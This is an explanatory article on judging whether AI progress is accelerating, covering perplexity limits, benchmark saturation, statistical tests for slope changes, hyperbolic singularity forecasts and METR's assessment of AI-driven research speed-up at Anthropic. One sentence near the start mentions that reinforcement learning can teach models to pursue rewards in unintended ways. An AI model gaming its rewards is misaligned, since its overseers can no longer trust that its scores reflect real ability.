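GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points, more than a year of progress at Epoch's rate, but have almost the same perplexity. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A perplexity limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate perplexity scores, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) agree that companies could game the measure, noting that a model could be extremely capable without ever using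 the letter "Z". They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none.

Manipulation matters less to someone who only wants to observe the pace of progress, since companies have little reason to distort a figure that has no consequences. But perplexity also misses some progress, which is a problem for any use. Mowshowitz points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An observer who relied on it would have seen almost no progress while companies were turning chatbots into reasoning models and agents.

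### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to tell them apart. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch, went through the same process much faster. The best score was about 5 per cent when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

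Saturation can make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration followed by a slowdown. In the formula behind the capability index, test scores change slowly near 0 per cent, quickly around 50 and slowly again near 100. An improvement that raises a score from 50 to 60 per cent would raise a score of 97.6 per cent only to about 98.4. The index corrects for this, but only while some of its tests are still hard for the best models. If all the tests saturated together, the index would flatten, much as it would if AI had stopped improving.

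### Work that software cannot grade

Developers build most benchmarks from tasks like coding and arithmetic because software can quickly check whether a program runs or a calculation is right. Automatic checking also makes these tasks suitable for reinforcement learning, so they are the kind of work companies find easiest to train models to do. Models may therefore improve faster on benchmarks than on other work.

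METR has tried to measure how messy its tasks are on a 16-point scale. Tasks from its two main sources averaged 3.2 in the original study, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's November 2026 evaluation included work that needs more judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

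The Remote Labor Index is a better test of messy work. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). So AI is improving quickly at messy work too, though from a lower level. But the index is only about a year old, so we can't use it to compare the present pace with that of 2023 or 2024.

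A high score on a capability index doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

Companies' internal records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 the company's agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. By February, Opus 4.6 had already reached a 50 per cent success rate on METR's tidier tasks that would take a person 14 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that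 the gap is growing.

Naam is right about the level, but the company figures are less reliable for judging the trend. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and they may assign harder ones as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Measuring agents on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but the tasks people do at a company change.

### Unreleased models

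Public scores usually cover only models that people outside the company can use. This matters most during an intelligence explosion, when a company, before selling its best model, would use it to help develop the next one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR had access to scores for three internal Anthropic models better than any the public had seen when it estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

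Changes in the delay before release can also distort the apparent pace. Suppose a company improves its models at a steady rate for two years. If it lengthens the delay from two months to eight over the first year, the public will see only six months of progress in that time and might conclude that AI has slowed to half its former speed. If the company then cuts the delay back to two months over the second year, the public will see eighteen months of progress that year.

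A company can publish a model's perplexity without releasing the model, which is an advantage of this measure. OpenAI's chart included a model that was still internal. Anthropic also accepts that outsiders need to see more, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computation. Those figures would help explain a change of pace, but outsiders would still need dated ability scores for internal models to establish that the pace had changed.

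## Telling a real acceleration from noise

Dated scores for every internal model would help outsiders separate a company's rate of AI progress from the effects of chance. Every score contains some error, and a model can turn out better or worse than the trend for reasons unrelated to the pace of research, so three good results in a row could reflect faster progress or luck. A test for a change of slope estimates how often luck alone would produce such a run, and how many more models an observer needs to see to tell the difference.

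### Testing for a change of slope

Suppose a capability index has risen by 15 points a year for so long that nobody disputes the rate. One new model appears each quarter, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of models fall within 3 points of it. These numbers are invented, but the scatter is realistic. In July 2026 Anthropic scored its model Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on its version of the index, with a 95 per cent range from 158.0 to 167.3, which implies a typical error of about 2.4 points.

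An observer suspects that progress sped up on a date chosen beforehand. They draw the best-fitting straight line through the models released since then and compare its slope with the old 15 points a year. Because of the scatter, the new slope has a standard error, or typical error, of

standard error = 3 / (0.25 × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

where n is the number of models and 0.25 is the gap between them in years. The error shrinks quickly as n grows, because each extra model both averages out some of the scatter and lengthens the period. A common convention is to accept a change once the new slope is two standard errors above the old one. If nothing had changed, luck would produce a slope that steep about 2.3 per cent of the time.

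| Models since the change | Months from first to last | Standard error, points a year | Slope doubled (15 extra points): standard errors above the old slope | Slope 1.3 times as steep (4.5 extra points): standard errors above the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 12 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 18 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
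| 8 | 21 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 2.4 |

In the average case, an observer can detect a doubled slope after four models, which span nine months, and a slope 1.3 times as steep after about seven models, which span a year and a half. With seven models, the observer would still miss the smaller acceleration about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nine models, spanning two years.

The observer can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. With a threshold of one standard error, the observer can detect a doubled slope after three models and the smaller acceleration after five, but steady progress triggers a false alarm 16 per cent of the time. A threshold of three standard errors cuts false alarms to about one in 740, but detecting the smaller acceleration then takes nine or ten models. Repeating the test every quarter creates more chances for a false alarm, so the risk over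 several years is higher than any of these figures. The only way to reduce both the delay and the false alarms is to measure better. If scores scattered by 1.5 points instead of 3, three models would be enough to detect a doubled slope and five to detect the smaller acceleration.

A single jump can also look like a lasting acceleration, and nobody can tell the two apart on the day the first high score appears. Suppose the index jumps by 6 points in one quarter and then keeps rising at its old pace. A line from the last model before the jump to the first one after it rises at 39 points a year, 2.6 times the old rate. A line fitted to four models, starting from the same one, rises at about 22 points a year, and a line fitted to seven rises at under 18.

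### Choosing the break after seeing the data

People rarely choose the date of the break beforehand. They begin to suspect an acceleration because a recent model did well, and then look back for when it started. An unusually low score is the natural place to put the break, because the line from there looks steepest.

Suppose progress is still steady, and five successive models differ from the trend by chance, by +2, −4, −1, +1 and +5 points. An observer who starts the new line at the second model gets a slope of 26.6 points a year, which is 2.2 standard errors above the old slope and passes the test. If they include the first model, the slope drops to 19.4, which is only 1.2 standard errors above the old slope and fails the test.

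Someone who tries every starting point, from the last three models to the last twelve, and reports the strongest result will raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of the time, even though each test alone has a 2.3 per cent risk. Choosing among several indexes or companies increases the risk further.

One remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a curve on how closely it fits but penalises it for every quantity the analyst adjusted to make it fit. A break adds two such quantities, its date and a second slope. With 20 models, the broken line scores better than a straight one only if it cuts the sum of the squared errors by at least 26 per cent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one break. It also tries separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and four curves that bend upwards at different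 speeds. Comparing these shapes guards against mistaking a gradual bend for a sharp break.

Another remedy is to rerun the test for earlier dates, using only the data that existed at the time. If many past models also looked like breaks when they came out, the latest apparent break deserves little attention.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to apply these ideas when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was far above the company's own trend. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic introduced a test for a change of slope. Using only the models that had set a new high on its index, it fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first.

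Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of growth after the break to growth before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The larger figure depends almost entirely on one new model. If scores scatter by 3 points, the slope of a line through two models two months apart has a standard error of about 25 points a year, which makes it a very imprecise estimate of the true pace.

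Anthropic removed groups of tests and models to see whether the ratio held up. It also refitted the index at each past release to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it came out. It was most worried about the choice of tests, because few were hard enough for Mythos Preview and a different reasonable selection could have made the model look more or less exceptional. It concluded that its trend had bent upwards but did not know whether this would continue.

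Todd considered what might explain six months of progress in two months. It could be a fluke, since one uncertain score should hardly change anyone's estimate of the trend. Anthropic had also been behind on Epoch's index and may have been catching up. Or the company may have trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing the size at that rate. A more lasting cause would be AI learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, which would help with tasks of any length. Finally, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, in which case the feedback behind an intelligence explosion had begun.

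These explanations lead to different predictions. If the score was a fluke, the next models should return to the old trend line. If it came from catching up or from one very large training run, they should stay above the line for a while without pulling further away. If it came from feedback, the gap should grow. Todd thought luck, catching up and a large training run were the most plausible causes, but could not rule out the others and thought it was too early to tell.

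Anthropic rejected feedback more firmly. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made them without much help from AI. The models they had were also older and weaker than Mythos Preview. During the first weeks of internal use, employees credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but on closer inspection these were smaller than they had seemed, or the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admitted that the interviews were its most direct evidence and also the part it could least support in public, although it gave external reviewers more detail.

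### What the indicators showed

Todd named five things to watch over the following three months. One was the length of task Mythos Preview could complete with 80 per cent reliability on METR's test, which he expected to be about six hours. The blogger abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, had predicted five and a half hours from Anthropic's index. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

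Some readers took this to mean that the jump was smaller than it had seemed, but METR had tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's score was for the version it announced in April. Britain's AI Security Institute later found a substantial gap between the two versions on some tests of hacking ability. METR's result was also well above the trend, even though it fell short of the prediction. Opus 4.6 had managed about one hour, and if time horizons doubled every three or four months, two more months would have brought the figure to about an hour and a half.

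Todd's second indicator was whether the next one or two major models would also be above trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 were both on the old trend line, but they belonged to Anthropic's smaller class of models and neither set a new high. Mythos 5 then scored 161.3 and Opus 5 scored 162.1. Both were above the old line, and Opus 5 was the first model in its class to exceed it. In July Anthropic interpreted this as a continuation of the change it had seen in April, with no further steepening, but called the picture "not conclusive". Two later models above the old line make a fluke much less likely, but they fit a single lasting jump about as well as they fit a new slope.

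Todd also hoped for better estimates of uplift, meaning how much more researchers produce with AI than without it. In April he accepted an outside estimate of about 1.6 times, whereas Anthropic's own staff had reported about four. In July METR (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Under standard economic assumptions, it calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before and no wordier. The result describes the second quarter of 2026, after Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, so it cannot explain the jump in April, but it makes later feedback more plausible than Todd's figure did.

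The remaining indicators were Anthropic's revenue and the price of computing, and they would be weak evidence whichever way they moved. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This increase could have happened without any company growing faster than before, because OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and a total grows faster as its faster-growing part becomes a larger share. For example, if one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

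The price of renting AI chips had usually fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but it rose by 30 per cent in the four months before Todd wrote. He expects prices to climb as AI workers become more valuable. A chip shortage or the sudden popularity of coding agents would also raise prices, so a rising price shows that demand for computing exceeds supply, but not that AI is progressing faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided clearer evidence six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It estimated, as Rodriguez reported, that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it drew on scores for unreleased models, which Todd did not have. The acceleration may not have begun with Mythos Preview, because a one-off jump followed by a separate change of pace would leave a similar record. Todd was right that the evidence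 in April was inconclusive, but anyone who needed firmer evidence before acting had to wait at least six months.

### A hyperbola that reached infinity on schedule

Some observers fit a hyperbola to the whole history without asking whether the slope has changed, because the formula gives a date for the singularity. In the best-known attempt, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

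Biologists usually assume that a growing population slows down as its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population can form better coalitions against nature, so they let the growth rate rise with the population. If it rises in direct proportion, the result is the simple hyperbolic growth described earlier. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

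N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was only 7 per cent. The fraction .87 of a year corresponds to mid-November, but the date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the precise day was a joke. They estimated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date within 300 years, and Napoleon within 30. Technology had always kept up with the need for food, they added, so the authors' great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

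The formula gives the following values for the start of each year, beside rounded figures for the real population.

| Year | Formula, billions | Real population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For thirty years the formula predicted population well, and if anything its figures were too low. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it came closer to the truth in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that the population fell behind the curve around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* shows the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The exact year depends on whose population figures one uses.

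Population growth had begun to slow long before that. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) says growth peaked in 1970, at 2.1 per cent, though more recent estimates put the peak in the 1960s. The paper also lists the years in which the population reached each billion, so one can calculate how fast it grew and compare this with the growth the formula required.

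| Period | Real growth per year | Growth required by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1974 (3 to 4 billion) | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974 to 1987 (4 to 5 billion) | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 to 1999 (5 to 6 billion) | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Until the early 1970s the population grew faster than the formula required, so it rose above the predicted totals. Growth then dropped below the required rate, but the population stayed above those totals until the 1990s. For perhaps fifteen years after the process behind the growth had changed, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula still held. Checking the growth rate would have revealed the failure much sooner. For AI, this means checking whether the latest doubling was as short as the hyperbola predicts, and paying less attention to how well the curve fits old scores.

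The slowdown came mainly from falling birth rates, and the global rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The United Nations expects the population to reach about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, marked the predicted date with a conference on end-of-the-world predictions. In October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall returned to the prediction in *Science*, which had published it. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (2026), he notes that the world has come nowhere near the predicted singularity.

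### Later fits and later dates

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise four decades after von Foerster, with population data up to 1998 and a more flexible formula:

population = A + B(T − t)^z

Here T is the date of the singularity, and A, B and z are numbers chosen to fit the data. The best fit put T at 2078. Allowing the population to oscillate around the curve, in waves that grow shorter as T approaches, helped bring the date to 2052, plus or minus ten years. World output and stock-market indexes gave a similar date.

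Johansen and Sornette acknowledged that such fits are weak. With so few and such irregular data, many combinations of parameter values match the history almost equally well, with typical errors that differ by no more than a few per cent. When they fixed T, the date at which the curve goes vertical, at 2030, 2040 and 2050, all three curves captured the recent acceleration. Later dates fitted recent centuries better but early ones worse. Most of the data came from times when growth was slow, and on a hyperbola those years only weakly constrain the exact value of T.

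Other fits have produced different dates. Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, fitted a similar curve to economic output per person in three countries over about eight centuries. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used population figures up to 2023 and found that the hyperbola describes growth only from about 1700. Before that, the population first grew exponentially and then somewhat faster. Von Foerster and his co-authors had therefore fitted a single curve to two thousand years that contained more than one kind of growth.

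| Fit | What it describes | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population to 1958 | 2026, ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | World population to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | World population and economic data | 2052, ± 10 years |
| Sibani and Rasmussen | Output per person in Sweden | 2023 |
| Sibani and Rasmussen | Output per person in the United Kingdom | 2026 |
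| Sibani and Rasmussen | Output per person in France | 2045 |
| Yakovenko | World population from about 1700 | 2030 |

Sweden's date has passed without its wealth becoming infinite. This is consistent with the view of Sibani and Rasmussen, shared by Johansen and Sornette, that the infinity means the process must change into something else before the date. Johansen and Sornette thought this change had already begun, and treated the slowdown after 1970 as the rounding-off of the singularity. The slowdown came some eighty years early, which they considered a short time compared with two thousand years of growth.

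This is reasonable in physics, where real materials never reach the infinities in the equations. But as a forecast, it is very hard to prove wrong, because faster growth would be taken as a sign that the singularity was approaching, and slower growth as a sign that it had started to arrive. Someone who applied the same reasoning to AI could count both a record-breaking model and a disappointing one as evidence of a singularity.

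A similar calculation is possible for AI time horizons, because their doubling time has fallen from about seven months to three or four. If the latest doubling took three months and each one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the time horizon will double infinitely many times within the next 27 months. If each takes 5 per cent less, this will take 57 months, and if the doubling time stays at three months, the curve never reaches infinity. An observer would have to measure doubling times to within a few per cent to tell these cases apart soon. But the uncertainty range around METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spanned about three and a half doublings.

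## Finding out whether AI is causing the acceleration

An acceleration can have causes other than the feedback that I. J. Good described. An AI company may speed up because it has bought more chips, hired more researchers, obtained better data or found a better way of training. To isolate AI's contribution, investigators estimate how much more people produce with AI (the uplift), work out how much faster the whole company should progress as a result (the speed-up factor), and check whether anything else changed at the same time.

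### Why self-reports mislead

The easiest way to measure uplift is to ask the people who use AI, but they can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The slowdown applies only to the tools of that time. The developers' error of some 40 percentage points is still relevant because nobody who uses AI on a task can observe how long the same task would have taken without it.

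METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it.

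As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for a comparison. One participant in METR's trial said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. If AI saves 90 per cent of the time on such tasks and 10 per cent on the rest, a trial that includes only the rest will show a saving of 10 per cent. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

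METR returned to self-reports in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, this time asking separately about the speed of their work and its value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save a week over building it by hand, but they would never have built it without AI, and it may add little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. For March 2025, respondents estimated 1.3 times as much value, though METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group at that time.

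METR's own employees, who knew about that trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

Anthropic had previously relied on weaker surveys. Fewer than 20 employees answered the ones it published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about 130 answered a Slack poll for Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it objected to the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR now recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become.

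### From uplift to speed-up

Even an accurate uplift figure would not be a speed-up factor. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and they do not get more chips for those experiments just because they write code faster. Economists often describe production that needs two inputs with a formula called Cobb–Douglas:

pace of research = labour^a × computing power^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the pace depends on labour. If AI multiplies the effective amount of labour by U and computing power follows its previous trend, the speed-up factor is U^a.

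If a is 0.4, the outside estimate of uplift that Todd accepted in April, 1.6, gives a speed-up of 1.6^0.4, or about 1.2. The estimate by Anthropic's own staff, 4, gives about 1.7. The pace of research would double only if uplift reached 5.7. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested an exponent of roughly 0.55, according to a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. With that exponent, the same uplifts give speed-ups of 1.3 and 2.1, and an uplift of 3.5 would double the pace. People who agree that researchers have become four times as productive can therefore disagree about whether research has doubled in speed.

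### What eight times as much code implies

Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the eightfold rise in code per person that METR used in July, but says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimated how large an uplift that rise implies, using his own modelling choices, which some of his colleagues at METR disagree with.

He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments, and that AI helps only with the coding. If the two kinds of work can replace each other to a moderate degree, the Cobb–Douglas formula applies and the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

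Kwa found that the answer hardly changes if coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other. One might expect it to be much lower, because extra code is then of little use without more of the other work. In the table, an elasticity of 0 means that neither kind of work can replace the other, and higher values mean that substitution is easier.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed needed for eight times as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
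|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible at any speed | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers don't want much extra code, so they would produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. They code 23 times as fast but spend 17 per cent of their time on it, down from 50. The other 83 per cent goes to everything else, which rises by a factor of 1.66. For this elasticity, total output is the harmonic mean of the two increases:

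2 / (1/8 + 1/1.66) = 2.75

At an elasticity of 0, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could double their other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore rules out an elasticity of 0. An elasticity of 0.3 is also implausible, because it would mean Anthropic's researchers spend less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week on code.

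The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, code written with AI was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long as code written without it. The central estimate was 1.83, and if that holds for Anthropic's code, the real increase is 4.4-fold. When Kwa also assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. But AI probably helps with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5.

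His note also gives the amount of code per person for earlier quarters. The table below shows the speed-up this implies over time, using his simplest formula and the two exponents above.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied uplift | Speed-up if a is 0.4 | Speed-up if a is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
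| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

These rough figures suggest that AI helped modestly at the end of 2025 and substantially by the middle of 2026. They also explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, even though its researchers were producing more than twice as much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Uplift can be used to estimate how much AI should have sped up a company. In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR also measured how much the company had accelerated and looked for the causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

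The investigators held about 15 interviews. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, their data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. Anthropic had itself published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released. Three of these finished training between July and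 October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, which could exaggerate the acceleration, or that the company might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it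 is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the trend line on METR's chart with a single large jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This line also fits the scores well. If this is right, progress has still sped up, but part of the apparent acceleration was a one-off gain.

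#### Ruling out other causes

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than a year earlier, but compute that grows at its usual rate produces progress at the usual rate. To cause the acceleration, compute would have had to grow much faster than before. Anthropic's scores used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rise by about 29. If four times as much compute adds 5 points, as in the invented example used earlier for the capability index, training compute would have to grow almost 200-fold a year instead of fourfold to supply the difference, and anyone with access to the company's records would notice that.

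Other causes are harder to exclude. Rodriguez says that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has continued. That argument is persuasive for hiring, which would have to keep speeding up to sustain the acceleration, but less so for a breakthrough, because a new method can take more than a year to exploit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example.

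METR accepted that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. The figures for code are consistent with this, since they imply that AI was speeding up work by a factor of only 1.2 or 1.3 at that time. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. On the simplest reading, this means that if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

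#### The twelvefold claim

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and individual productivity gains are not the same as the company's overall gain. With an exponent of 0.4, a twelvefold uplift would make research 2.7 times as fast.

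Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a figure near 12 could be right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works backwards from the doubling. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She gives labour an exponent of 0.5, so the uplift must be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9. Because the easiest discoveries come first, uplift must also keep rising just to maintain the new pace, which brings her estimate to about 10.

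Cotra's first step shows why the simple conversion from uplift can overstate the acceleration. U^a is the speed-up of research on algorithms, and AI progress as a whole speeds up by less if much of it comes from larger training runs. Her agreement with the polls is weak support for them, because her uplift estimate depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.4 instead of 0.5, her range of 4 to 9 becomes 6 to 16. She also assumes at the start that AI has doubled the pace of progress, so her calculation cannot be evidence that it has.

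She also explains that a tenfold uplift would be as if each researcher could fit ten days of work into every day. This differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, whose members would get in one another's way and have to wait for one another. METR found no effect that large from AI working by itself. Staff said that AI mainly assisted people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff saw "signs of life".

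#### How METR could be wrong

METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, because AI was taking over more research tasks, and because the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. It may be too high because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because the index favours tasks that software can check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case comparing the past year with that period exaggerates the acceleration. The investigators disagreed with one another. They had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, and the evidence moved them away from that view.

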